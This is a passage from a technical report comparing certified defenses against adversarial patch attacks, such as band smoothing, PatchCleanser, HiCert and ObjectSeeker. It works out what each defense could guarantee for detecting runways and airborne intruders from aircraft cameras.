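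An earlier defense by the same researchers kept randomly chosen pixels instead. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it worked best with 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so the defense could only estimate the vote from a sample. Scattered pixels are also more likely than a block to include part of a patch. In an 8 by 8 pixel image, four random pixels include part of a 3 by 3 patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 by 2 block. A band has only 32 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the defense can try them all and count the votes exactly. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of certified images from 50% to 57%.

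### How many votes a patch can change

Bands overlap a patch in the same way as receptive fields do, except that a band starts at every column. A patch m pixels wide therefore touches

m + s − 1

bands of width s. Bands that run off the right edge continue at the left edge, so an image has as many bands as it has columns, and the count is the same everywhere.

The patch can change at most m + s − 1 votes, so the lead must be more than twice that number.

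In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands of 19 pixels. An attack can switch at most those 50 bands' votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the lead must be more than 100. If "dog" beats "cat" by 170 votes to 54, the worst attack leaves 120 to 104, and the certificate holds. If the vote is 160 to 64, an attack could change it to 110 to 114.

The same vote also shows how large a patch the image can withstand. A lead of 116 is enough to certify the image against any patch up to 39 pixels wide, whereas PatchGuard's robust masking certifies nothing once the patch is larger than its mask. This difference matters for aircraft because a patch on the ground takes up more of the image during the approach.

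Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. A patch touches (m + s − 1)² of them, a smaller share of all positions than with bands, but each block leaves much less of the image visible. Bands certified 53% of MNIST images, compared with at most 44% for blocks, while the difference on CIFAR-10 was small. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie considered large square masks, which leave a vertical and a horizontal band visible together. A 32-pixel patch would then touch about 20,000 of the 50,000 combinations of band positions, so the leading class would need to be ahead by about 40,000 votes.

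The classifier can also vote for every label whose score on a band exceeds a threshold, abstaining if none does. This helped greatly on MNIST, where many bands are completely black. Similarly, many bands in an approach image would contain only grass.

### Vision transformers

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified only 13.9% of images against a 42-pixel patch (about 2% of the image), and clean accuracy was 44.6%. In 2022, Salman, Jain and colleagues improved both figures in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* by using a vision transformer instead of an ordinary convolutional network. A vision transformer can skip the squares of the image that are completely hidden, while a convolutional network has to process them.

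Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, then trained a transformer in stages to reconstruct the surroundings of ever narrower bands. Li and colleagues started from a transformer that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The table compares the results on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
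|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| Small transformer (Salman and colleagues) | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| Larger transformer (Salman and colleagues) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| ECViT (Chen and colleagues) | 78.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 37.3% |
| ViP, large version (Li and colleagues) | 74.1% | 48.3% | 45.4% | 39.3% |

The small transformer is about the same size as ResNet-50, so most of the first improvement comes from the type of network. The small transformer also cut the time for 1,024 images from 150 seconds to 14. The larger transformer took 32 seconds, or 3.2 seconds when it used only every tenth band. The same network without a defense took 0.95 seconds. With every tenth band, the larger transformer certified 36.9% of images against both 1% and 2% patches. The rate is the same for both sizes because patches of 24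 and 32 pixels each touch at most five of these bands.

Masking defenses have since outperformed derandomized smoothing. In a 2026 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, three smoothing defenses had clean accuracies of 69% to 71% and certified 38% to 41% of images against 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% and certified 53.4% of images.

Smoothing has an advantage over PatchCURE on live images that may already contain a patch. If the lead on the live image is more than 2(m + s − 1), the clean image must have the same label, by the same reasoning as in MRCert. To guarantee such a proof for every attacked version of an image, the lead on the clean image must be more than twice that threshold. With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, this means a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. In the same comparison, the smoothing defense VOT met this condition for 12.1% of images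 with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% with 16-pixel patches. MRCert did somewhat better, with 15.6% and 38.7%.

### Labelling every pixel

The published extension of this method that comes closest to locating objects is for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents demasked smoothing, which divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the patch and makes five copies. The first copy shows strips 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows strips 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the others continue the pattern. An inpainting network fills in the hidden strips with plausible content, an ordinary segmentation network labels each copy, and a vote across the five results decides each pixel's label.

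A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring strips, so it can change at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label, at least three votes for that label remain after any attack, so the label is certified.

On the everyday scenes of the ADE20K dataset, an average of 46% of each image's pixels were both correct and certified against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. However, the segmentation's mean IoU on clean images fell from 53% to 25%. Certified recall was 41% for classes that fill a large part of the image, such as sky and road, but only 13% averaged over all classes.

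A second version of the defense leaves the original labels unchanged and raises alerts instead. It certified 64% of pixels against patches covering 1% of the image, but raised false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

By calculation, the five-copy version would fail against a 26-pixel patch for the runway in the example crop at 1 nautical mile. The strips would be 26 pixels wide and the 52-pixel runway would lie in two or three of them, so at least two of the five copies would contain no runway. The copies could agree only if the inpainting network generated a runway from the surrounding grass. Against an 11-pixel patch, the runway spans at least five strips, so every copy shows some of it.

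Even certifying every runway pixel would not be enough for a landing system. The box around these pixels would have an IoA of 1, but an attacker could enlarge the box by causing uncertified pixels elsewhere to be labeled "runway". Yatsura and colleagues give no useful bound on such false labels, so they give none on IoU.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) provides certified precision and recall for classifiers that list all the kinds of object in an image. Certified precision limits false labels, but the list doesn't include the objects' locations. Neither of the two detection defenses in the survey by Xiang and colleagues uses band smoothing. A review of certified object detection in *LipSSD* (2026) discusses median smoothing and the runway-box verification by Cohen and colleagues, but not band smoothing.

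### A majority vote on a small object

The simplest way to use bands on the aircraft tasks would be to have each band vote on whether the crop contains a runway. In the example crop at 1 nautical mile, only 52 + 19 − 1 = 70 of the 256 bands contain any of the runway, so "no runway" would win by 186 votes to 70 even if every band were classified correctly.

This wrong answer would also receive a certificate, because a 26-pixel patch touches 44 bands and the lead of 116 is more than twice that. Salman and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer when the useful information is in a small region, since many bands will not include it.

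### Using a lower threshold

The system could instead report a runway whenever the classifier detects one in more than t bands. Suppose that the classifier is correct on every band that the patch does not touch.

In a hiding attack, a 26-pixel patch can remove the votes of 44 of the 70 runway bands. The remaining 26 votes must exceed the threshold t for the runway to be detected, so t can be at most 25. In a phantom attack on a crop without a runway, the patch can create 44 false votes. Preventing a false detection therefore requires t to be at least 44, so no threshold works against both attacks.

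An 11-pixel patch touches 29 bands. At least 41 runway votes remain, so any threshold from 29 to 40 resists both attacks.

In general, a suitable threshold exists only if the number of bands that contain the object is more than twice the number that the patch touches. For an object w pixels wide, this means

w ≥ 2m + s.

With 19-pixel bands, certifying against a 26-pixel patch requires an object at least 71 pixels wide. Even one-pixel bands would require 53 pixels, one more than the runway has at 1 nautical mile. The runway reaches 71 pixels about 1,340 m from the threshold.

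A patch can affect the bands that contain the runway without overlapping the runway itself, because each band spans the full height of the crop. A patch on the grass before the runway or in the sky above it touches the same bands if it is in the same columns, however far it is from the runway vertically.

Horizontal bands should work better here because the runway is 80 pixels high. It appears in 98 bands, and thresholds from 44 to 53 resist both attacks with a 26-pixel patch. Each band would also show both sides of the runway. On ADE20K photographs, however, Yatsura and colleagues certified 32% of pixels with horizontal bands and 46% with vertical ones, probably because a vertical band crosses the horizon and shows more of the scene. Only a test on approach images would show which effect is stronger for runways.

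Square blocks allow a much wider range of thresholds. About 5,600 blocks of 19 by 19 pixels contain some runway, and a 26-pixel patch touches 1,936 blocks, so any threshold from 1,936 to about 3,600 would work. But a block covers only about 17 m across the runway threshold, so it lacks context, as BagNet's features do.

### When the bands make mistakes

Real networks will misclassify some bands, which narrows the range of usable thresholds. Missed runway bands lower the highest threshold that prevents hiding, and false votes in runway-free crops raise the lowest threshold that prevents phantoms. For vertical bands and an 11-pixel patch, a clean runway crop must get at least 59 more votes than a runway-free crop. A network that classified every band correctly would give them 70 and 0 votes, so a real one can make at most 11 mistakes across the two crops.

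Misses in the outermost bands could easily use up this allowance. The runway narrows towards its far end, so a band that includes only the runway's outer six columns shows a triangle 6 pixels wide and 30 high. If the network needs at least seven columns to recognise a runway, it misses the runway in 12 of the 70 bands, which leaves no usable threshold.

False votes are just as serious. If the network wrongly reports a runway in 5% of the 256 bands of an empty crop, it makes about 13 mistakes. These would probably come in groups, because neighbouring bands share 18 of their 19 columns. A taxiway 23 m wide would be about 26 pixels wide at this distance and would appear in 44 bands. If the network mistook the taxiway for a runway in all of them, the error would do as much harm as a 26-pixel patch.

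### The vote on an intruder

The table applies the same reasoning to one 256-pixel tile of sky, assuming vertical bands, perfect classification and the example intruder's 11 m wingspan.

| Intruder and patch | Bands with intruder | Bands touched by patch | t to resist hiding | t to resist phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, 26-pixel patch | 96 | 44 | at most 51 | at least 44 |
| 300 m, 9-pixel patch (1 m² of paint) | 96 | 27 | at most 68 | at least 27 |
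| 1,000 m, 26-pixel patch | 41 | 44 | impossible | at least 44 |
| 1,000 m, 3-pixel patch (1 m² of paint) | 41 | 21 | at most 19 | at least 21 |

At 300 m, the vote could withstand both patches, although the range for the larger one allows few errors. Vertical bands suit a level aircraft because it is much wider than it is tall. Only 37 horizontal bands would contain the intruder, and the 26-pixel patch could touch all of them.

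At 1,000 m, the larger patch hides the intruder completely. The paint narrowly fails the test for both attacks together. But paint on an intruder can't create a phantom in an empty tile, because the aircraft carrying it is there. If painted intruders are the only concern, the phantom limit no longer applies, and any threshold up to 19 works. The paint leaves 20 of 41 bands untouched, but only 10 of 35 features with DetectorGuard's BagNet.

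With the lower threshold of t = 19, any patch two or more pixels wide, including a sticker on the window in front of the camera, could trigger a false alert in an empty tile. The system's designers would have to decide whether a missed aircraft or a needless manoeuvre is more dangerous.

A successful vote does not produce a bounding box. Knowing which tile contains an intruder may be enough to alert a pilot, but knowing only that a crop contains a runway is not enough to land. The runway vote could serve as a check on an ordinary detector, with an alert whenever the vote is for a runway and the detector returns no runway box. This would catch a patch that removes the detector's box, but not one that moves the box onto a taxiway.

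## Masking parts of the image

Masking is the reverse of derandomized smoothing. It covers a small part of the image and leaves the rest visible, so an ordinary network can work almost normally. The defense repeats this with masks in many positions. Only a mask that covers the whole patch is sure to give a trustworthy result. The patch's location is unknown, so the defense needs a rule for choosing among the results.

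### Two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published such a rule for image classifiers in 2022, in a defense called PatchCleanser. Its masks must be large and numerous enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. A mask M pixels wide can cover a patch p pixels wide at M − p + 1 positions along each axis. In the example crop, a 64-pixel mask covers a 26-pixel patch at 39 of its 231 possible positions per axis, so the defense needs six masks per axis, or 36 in total.

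In the first round, the classifier labels the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If they disagree, it adds a second mask, in every position, to each masked image with a minority label. If any of these images keeps its minority label under every second mask, PatchCleanser outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

The defense is certain to return the correct label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. Suppose the correct label is "runway", and a patch makes most of the masked images come out as "road". One mask covers the patch, and that masked image keeps the label "runway" whichever second mask the defense adds, so "runway" passes the second round. A masked image labelled "road" can't pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes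 the label to "runway". If "runway" is the majority label instead, the defense returns it because no wrong label can pass.

For the runway at 1 nautical mile, this condition limits the size of the masks. Two 64-pixel masks, one above the other, can hide the whole runway box, which is 52 pixels wide and 80 high. Two 45-pixel masks can't, because the runway's near corners are 52 pixels apart, so hiding both corners takes both masks and leaves the far end visible. Covering the crop takes 144 masks of this size, and the worst pair leaves only 7 of the box's 52 columns visible. With 32-pixel masks, at least half of the box stays visible, but the defense needs 1,089 masks.

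If the classifier were right every time, masking would rule out both hiding and phantom attacks with a 26-pixel patch, which a vote over vertical bands can't do at this distance. The output would still be only the label "runway" or "no runway".

### One round, or an alert

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two rounds with one. The researchers arrange the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label. On ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, the researchers report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser using the same type of network.

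This figure deserves caution because the paper's theorems establish how many masks guarantee the coverage, but not that the voting rule then returns the correct label. As described, the rule seems to fail against some patches that a certificate has to rule out, even when the coverage is guaranteed. By the paper's formula, the ImageNet test needs 1,176 masks, six of which cover the patch. Suppose the attacker's patch leaves a seventh masked image with the correct label and changes all the others to "road". The correct label now appears seven times instead of six, so the rule falls back on the majority and outputs "road".

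*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a defense that may raise an alert instead of correcting the label. Earlier defenses of this kind raise an alert whenever a masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one. They can certify an image only if every masked version gets the correct label. HiCert can also certify an image that gets wrong labels when masked, provided that the network's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold τ.

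In exchange, HiCert raises an alert whenever a masked image has the same label as the unmasked image but a confidence below τ. If an attacker produces a wrong label, then under the mask that covers the patch, the network gives either a different label or the same wrong label with low confidence. HiCert raises an alert in both cases.

With τ = 0.8 and a 2% patch, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.3% to 82.0%, almost the network's clean accuracy of 82.5%. But the share of correctly labelled clean images that caused an alert rose from 16.0% to 48.6%.

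HiCert probably couldn't certify the example intruder at 1,000 m against a 26-pixel patch because, like MRCert, it has trouble with objects that fit under a mask. Certification would require the network to have low confidence when it classifies clear sky as containing no aircraft, and such a network would also raise alerts in empty tiles.

PatchCleanser, CertMask and HiCert all classify whole images, and all three choose their masks for a known maximum patch size. ObjectSeeker does neither.

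### How ObjectSeeker works

ObjectSeeker draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k evenly spaced horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and blacking out each part in turn gives 4k masked images, or 120 for the default k = 30. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks removes the patch completely, whatever the patch's size or shape.

The defense then works in four steps:

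1. An ordinary detector runs on the unmasked image. Its boxes are the base boxes, which a patch may have corrupted.
2. The same detector runs on each masked image. ObjectSeeker keeps only boxes with high confidence. In the tests with the YOLOR detector on VOC, a confidence threshold of 0.5 for base boxes meant a threshold of 0.9 for masked images.
3. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image if a base box of the same class covers more than a share τ of it. The default is τ = 0.6. (This τ has nothing to do with HiCert's.)
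4. It merges the remaining boxes into groups, joining two boxes if one covers about 90% or more of the other. The output consists of the base boxes and one enclosing box for each group.

On a clean image, the base box around an object usually covers the boxes from the masked images, so step 3 removes them and the output is almost unchanged. In a hiding attack, the base box is missing, so step 3 leaves the boxes from the masked images in the output.

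### Why the certificate holds

Let b_gt be the object's true box, and let b_m be a box that the detector finds when the mask covers the whole patch. The attacker can't change b_m, because the masked image doesn't depend on the patch's content. However, the attacker may control every base box and use one to make ObjectSeeker discard b_m.

Take the runway box of 52 by 80 pixels, which has an area of 4,160. Suppose b_m is 40 by 50 pixels and 200 of its 2,000 pixels lie outside the runway box. There are two cases:

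- ObjectSeeker keeps b_m. The box covers 1,800 pixels of the runway box, so its IoA is 1,800 / 4,160 = 0.43.
- ObjectSeeker discards b_m. Some base box must then cover more than 60% of it, or 1,200 pixels. At most 200 of these lie outside the runway box, so the base box covers more than 1,000 pixels of the runway box. Its IoA is above 1,000 / 4,160 = 0.24, and it stays in the output.

The attacker's best option therefore still leaves a box with an IoA of more than 0.24. In general, the guaranteed value is

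(|b_m|·τ − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|,

where |b| is the area of a box and b_m \ b_gt is the part of b_m outside the true box. If this value is greater than the required threshold T, the proof succeeds for that patch position. Merging can't undo it, because a merged box contains all the boxes in its group, and enlarging a box never lowers its IoA.

Every patch position in the stated set must have at least one suitable box. At T = 0, a box is suitable if less than 60% of its area lies outside the true box.

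### Certified recall on photographs

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with two detectors, YOLOR and one based on the Swin vision transformer. The table shows certified recall against a square patch covering 1% of the image, at T = 0 and with the class label included in the guarantee. Clean recall is 0.8, except on COCO, where it is 0.6.

| Dataset and detector | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
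|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI, Swin | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

These values are well above DetectorGuard's, in part because ObjectSeeker runs a full-strength detector on every masked image. This requires 120 additional detector runs, and average precision on clean images falls by only about one percentage point. Without the guarantee for the class label, certified recall on VOC and COCO is about 2 to 4 points higher. These higher figures may be the fairer comparison for a detector whose only class is "runway", since it can't mistake a half-hidden runway for a similar class.

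The 1% patch size is a convention from this line of research. Xiang and colleagues chose it to represent a stronger attacker than the one in DetectorGuard's original tests. They note that an earlier attack had worked with a corner patch covering less than 0.5% of the image.

They partly attribute the low values for over-patches to objects smaller than the patch, which make up 47.2% of the objects in COCO. The runway is also that small in the example camera's full frame for nearly the whole approach.

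For over-patches, the guarantee also provides little assurance about the quality of the box. Averaged over all thresholds T from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC with YOLOR is about 4% for over-patches, compared with 34.5% for far-patches.

### Larger patches, other shapes and two patches

When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall fell gradually for over-patches but barely changed for close-patches and far-patches. If a line separates the patch from the object, masking the patch's side of the line removes a large patch as well as a small one.

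The patch's shape also had little effect on certified recall. For rectangles covering 1% of the image, with one side up to 16 times as long as the other, recall stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for over-patches and was 58.8% or 58.9% for far-patches. This is useful against panels on the ground near an airport. A certificate for a rectangle also covers any shape that fits inside it.

Two patches are harder to remove because a single half-image mask may not cover both. Xiang and colleagues therefore combined these masks in pairs and tested them against two square patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches.

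These figures aren't full certificates. Two patches can be placed in so many combinations of positions that the researchers checked only one in 2,500, on 200 VOC images. Some of the objects they counted may be vulnerable to a combination they skipped, so the true shares could be lower.

### A limit on the size of the box

The variant of ObjectSeeker that guarantees a minimum IoU treats boxes separately if they are more than 5% of the image's width and height away from the mask. These boxes show whole objects, so duplicates are nearly identical, and the variant discards a box only if its IoU with another is above 0.8. Boxes close to the mask often show only parts of objects, so IoU can't reliably identify duplicates there. The guarantee therefore covers only far-patches.

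At a required IoU of 0.5, the variant certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects with YOLOR, compared with 34.9% and 28.6% with Swin. Swin had done better than YOLOR on VOC at T = 0, so a detector that is good at finding objects in partly masked images isn't necessarily the better choice when the box must also fit the object.

The proof again allows for the worst box that could replace the correct one. Let A be the area that only the true box covers, C the area that only the masked image's box covers, and B the area they share. The guaranteed IoU is

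(0.8·B − 0.2·C) / (A + B + C).

If the runway's box at 1 nautical mile is the right size but shifted sideways, this stays above 0.5 as long as the shift is no more than 10 pixels. The example intruder's box can be off vertically by up to 3 pixels at 300 m, but only 1 pixel at 1,000 m. Both limits are calculated from the formula. The runway's limit seems achievable, but the intruder's at 1,000 m would be hard to meet even without a mask.

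### Lines across the runway

ObjectSeeker places its lines ⌈W/(k + 1)⌉ pixels apart, where W is the image width. With k = 30, this is 79 pixels on the example camera's full frame, or about 3% of its width. Most objects in photographs are much wider than that. The table shows how many lines cross the runway in the example approach, assuming level wings and a camera pointed at the horizon along the centreline.

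| Distance | Runway box (pixels) | Vertical lines | Horizontal lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 17 × 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 nautical mile | 52 × 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 nautical miles | 172 × 144 | 2 | 2 |

If no line crosses the runway, each mask hides either the whole runway or none of it. Any mask that hides a patch inside the runway therefore hides the whole runway, so ObjectSeeker can't certify the runway even against a one-pixel patch. In the example approach, no line crosses the runway until the aircraft is about 4.2 km from the threshold. Turning the camera slightly would move the runway relative to the lines, but at 3 nautical miles it would still fall between lines in about 39% of positions.

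A single line isn't enough either. At 1 nautical mile, a horizontal line crosses the runway about 10 pixels above its near end. A patch two pixels high can lie across this line so that neither of the line's masks removes all of it. The masks from other lines that do remove it also hide the whole runway. Pointing the camera differently doesn't help, because two parallel lines 79 pixels apart can't both cross a 52-by-80-pixel box. If one line on each axis crosses the box, a 2-by-2-pixel patch can cover the point where they meet.

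Two lines on the same axis can be enough if the distance between them is at least the size of the patch. For example, if the runway's 80 rows are numbered from the far end and lines cross it after rows 20 and 50, a patch 26 pixels high can't cross both lines. If it crosses the first line, a mask over everything above the second hides the patch and leaves the last 30 rows of the runway visible. If it crosses the second line, a mask over everything below the first hides the patch and leaves the first 20 rows visible. The certificate then depends on whether the detector can recognise a runway from the visible piece.

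Patches beside the runway are easier to mask. At 1 nautical mile, a panel on the ground just before the threshold lies below the line that crosses the runway. Masking everything below this line removes the panel and leaves 70 of the runway's 80 rows visible. But it also hides both near corners, so the guaranteed box may be useless for computing the aircraft's position.

On the full frame, finer lines would help. Spacing them 10 pixels apart requires k = 244, which gives 976 masked images. At 1 nautical mile, removing an upright 11-by-11-pixel screen would leave at least 30 of the runway's 80 rows visible, wherever the screen is. At 3 nautical miles, the same screen is about 4 pixels wide, and at least 11 of 41 rows would remain visible. Xiang and colleagues found little benefit from more than 30 lines on VOC, but the objects in those images were much larger relative to the image.

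### Lines across the crop

In the example crop, the default 30 lines per axis are only 9 pixels apart. At 1 nautical mile, at least five vertical and eight horizontal lines cross the runway. Cropping the full frame therefore reduces the number of masked images needed from almost 1,000 to 120.

A 26-pixel patch can touch up to four of the 9-pixel strips between lines, so the masks may have to cover 36 rows or columns. The masks also hide everything on one side of the patch, and the attacker will place the patch near the middle of the runway to make both remaining pieces small. The larger piece may have only 22 of the runway's 80 rows at 1 nautical mile and only 3 of 41 at 3 nautical miles. At 0.3 nautical miles, it has at least 68 of 172 columns.

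Even if the detector finds these pieces, the guaranteed IoA is low. A box around 22 of 80 rows has an IoA of at most 0.28, and allowing for step 3 lowers the guarantee to 0.17. A patch in the middle leaves less than half of the runway on either side, however large the runway gets, so the guarantee stays below 0.3. A detector could do better if it could reliably guess how far the runway extends behind the mask. Since the corner stage needs a box around the entire runway, ObjectSeeker's over-patch certificate could at best support an alert that a runway is there.

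Masking out a ground panel leaves more of the runway visible than masking out a 26-pixel square. At 0.3 nautical miles, the 10 m panel is only 3 pixels high, so it touches at most two horizontal strips and leaves at least 63 of the runway's 144 rows visible. ObjectSeeker needs no adjustment for the panel, because its masks don't depend on the patch's shape.

### Lines across an intruder

On the full frame, the default lines are too far apart for an intruder. At 300 m, the intruder's box is 78 by 19 pixels, so at most one line per axis can cross it. At 1,000 m, the box is 23 by 6 pixels, and no line crosses it in about two thirds of positions.

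In a 256-pixel tile, the lines are 9 pixels apart, and at least eight vertical lines cross the intruder at 300 m. If a 26-pixel patch covers the fuselage, at least 21 columns of the intruder remain on one side, about 3 m of wing. If the patch is the square metre of paint on the nose, at least 30 columns, or 4 m, remain. From the front, a wing at this distance is a pixel or two thick. The detector would have to report an aircraft with high confidence from a short, thin line next to a black area.

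With lines 9 pixels apart, even the paint may leave only three columns visible at 1,000 m. Lines 3 pixels apart would leave at least nine columns visible, but they require 340 masked images for each tile.

Small errors in the box's position also matter more for an intruder than for a runway. At this distance, a box of the correct height placed 4 pixels too far up has two thirds of its area outside the true box, so it can't certify anything, even at T = 0. The runway's box at 1 nautical mile could be off by more than 40 pixels vertically and still pass.

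### Patches far from the object

Masking is much more promising when the patch doesn't overlap the object. On the example camera's full frame, a far-patch is more than 245 pixels from the runway, and at least three of the default lines pass through a gap of that size. Hiding the patch then leaves the entire runway visible. The patch can be much larger than 1% of the image, as long as it stays on its side of a line. The detector must still recognise the runway with part of the scene blacked out.

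This matches a sticker on the window or lens, the attack in which a patch of 1% or more is most realistic. The full frame also has an advantage over the crop here, because it leaves enough room between the patch and the runway. A defended detector on the full frame could choose the crop for the corner stage, with some protection against the sticker. The IoU variant would suit this best, since it also limits the size of the box.

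The attacker can still try to place the sticker over the runway. At 1 nautical mile, a 245-pixel square overlaps the runway's box in only about 2% of its possible positions, but an attacker who knows the approach will choose one of them. For a window 5 cm in front of the lens, the sticker's centre would have to be within an area of roughly 7 by 8 mm. Inspecting this area before a flight might be practical. But in a crosswind the nose points away from the runway's heading and the area shifts by several millimetres, so the inspection would have to cover everywhere the runway could appear during the approach.

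An intruder can come from any direction, so a patch anywhere on the window could interfere with detecting one. Without a defense, a patch can sometimes affect detections far outside the area it covers. A far-patch certificate would at least show that a patch can't hide aircraft elsewhere in the view.

No one appears to have measured how well this works for objects as small as the runway at 1 nautical mile or the intruder at 300 m, which each fill less than 0.1% of the full frame. Xiang and colleagues report certified recall by object size, but their smallest group includes everything up to 5% of the image. In their results, larger objects tended to have higher certified recall.

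The other results are mixed. The 82.3% for KITTI is encouraging because its images come from a forward-looking camera on a moving vehicle. Certified recall is lower on COCO, which has many small objects, than on VOC, but clean recall was also set lower for COCO. In a test on VOC with k = 10, certified recall was 58.8% with 1,280-pixel images, 58.4% at 640 pixels and 41.2% at 320 pixels. This suggests that a detector needs a certain number of pixels on an object to find it reliably in a masked image.

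Masking may also hide the horizon, the surrounding airfield or the approach lights, which a detector could be using to recognise a distant runway. ObjectSeeker uses ordinary detectors without special training, but training them on half-masked approach images might reduce this problem. Much of this would be easy to test, because the certification procedure needs only clean, labelled images, such as those in LARD and the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, and no one has to design or print a patch.

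## What certification costs in clean detection, false alerts and computing time

Nearly all flights face no attacker, so the drawbacks of a certified defense arise mainly on clean images. ObjectSeeker can add false boxes to these images, DetectorGuard can raise false alerts, and both take extra computing time.

### Clean detection on photographs

Xiang and colleagues ran both defenses with the same two detectors. The table shows AP on clean images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For DetectorGuard, it also shows the share of clean images that triggered an alert, at a clean recall of 0.8 (0.6 on COCO).

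| Dataset and detector | No defense | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard | DetectorGuard's false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 5.2% |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 1.4% |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 0.2% |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 0.1% |

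Neither defense lowers AP by more than 1.4 points. The ObjectSeeker variant that guarantees a minimum IoU lowers AP slightly more, to 92.0% with Swin on VOC.

ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the unmasked image, so its AP falls only because of extra boxes. Some are duplicates that the pruning steps failed to remove. Others have the wrong label, for example when a half-hidden motorbike looks like a bicycle. When Xiang and colleagues ignored labels during pruning, AP rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on VOC and COCO. A detector whose only class is "runway" can't confuse one class with another in this way.

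DetectorGuard never adds a box, but an alert removes all the boxes in an image, and Xiang and Mittal then count every object in it as missed. With YOLOR on VOC, 5.2% of images trigger an alert, yet AP falls by only 1.3 points. AP combines results at all confidence thresholds, and alerts are rarer at low thresholds because the base detector draws more boxes, which account for more of the marks on the objectness map. An aircraft would run the detector at a single threshold, so the alert rate at that threshold matters more than AP.

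The losses are also small because the researchers tuned the defenses to limit them. Xiang and colleagues chose ObjectSeeker's default settings because they lowered AP by only about one point on validation images. Xiang and Mittal set a separate threshold for each dataset, and on VOC they aimed for alerts on fewer than 1% of images with their simulated perfect detector. Developers could probably tune either defense to a similar loss on aircraft images, but certified recall might then be much lower.

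### Trading clean detection for certified recall

The table summarises how the main settings affected results on VOC.

| Setting | Clean detection when it rises | Certified recall when it rises |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker: lines per axis, k | AP falls by less than 0.5 points | rises, but very little beyond 30 |
| ObjectSeeker: overlap limit, τ | AP falls | rises |
| ObjectSeeker: confidence threshold for masked images | precision rises | falls |
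| DetectorGuard: threshold for marking an object | fewer false alerts | falls |
| DetectorGuard: window size | fewer false alerts | falls |
| DetectorGuard: marks needed for a cluster | fewer false alerts | falls |

How much τ matters depends on how much of the object the certificate must cover. Suppose a box from a masked image covers exactly half of the runway's box and nothing else. The guaranteed IoA is then half of τ, or 0.3 at the default τ of 0.6 and 0.2 at a τ of 0.4. Both values exceed a T of 0, but only 0.3 exceeds a T of 0.2. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that lowering τ reduced certified recall far more at T = 0.2 than at T = 0.

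The confidence threshold for masked images, γ_m, follows from the threshold for the unmasked image, γ_b:

γ_m = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b)·β).

For YOLOR on COCO, α is 0.7 and β is 0.5. A base threshold of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.75 for masked images. A base threshold of 0.2 would give 0.6, so the minimum, α, applies instead. Lowering the base threshold then admits no more masked boxes, so certified recall stops rising once clean recall passes 70%.

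This minimum could be a problem for distant runways and intruders. Lowering the base threshold helps the ordinary detector report a faint object, but doesn't help certify that object if the detector's confidence in it is only 0.5 when it is half-masked. Lowering α would help, but would also let in more false boxes from the masked images.

### Why the loss may be larger on aircraft images

AP pools objects of all sizes, so errors on small objects may barely change it. About 10% of VOC objects cover less than 1% of the image. ObjectSeeker could draw a false extra box for one in ten of these small objects and lower overall precision by only about one point. The runway and the intruder each cover less than 1% of the example camera's full frame for nearly the whole approach or encounter.

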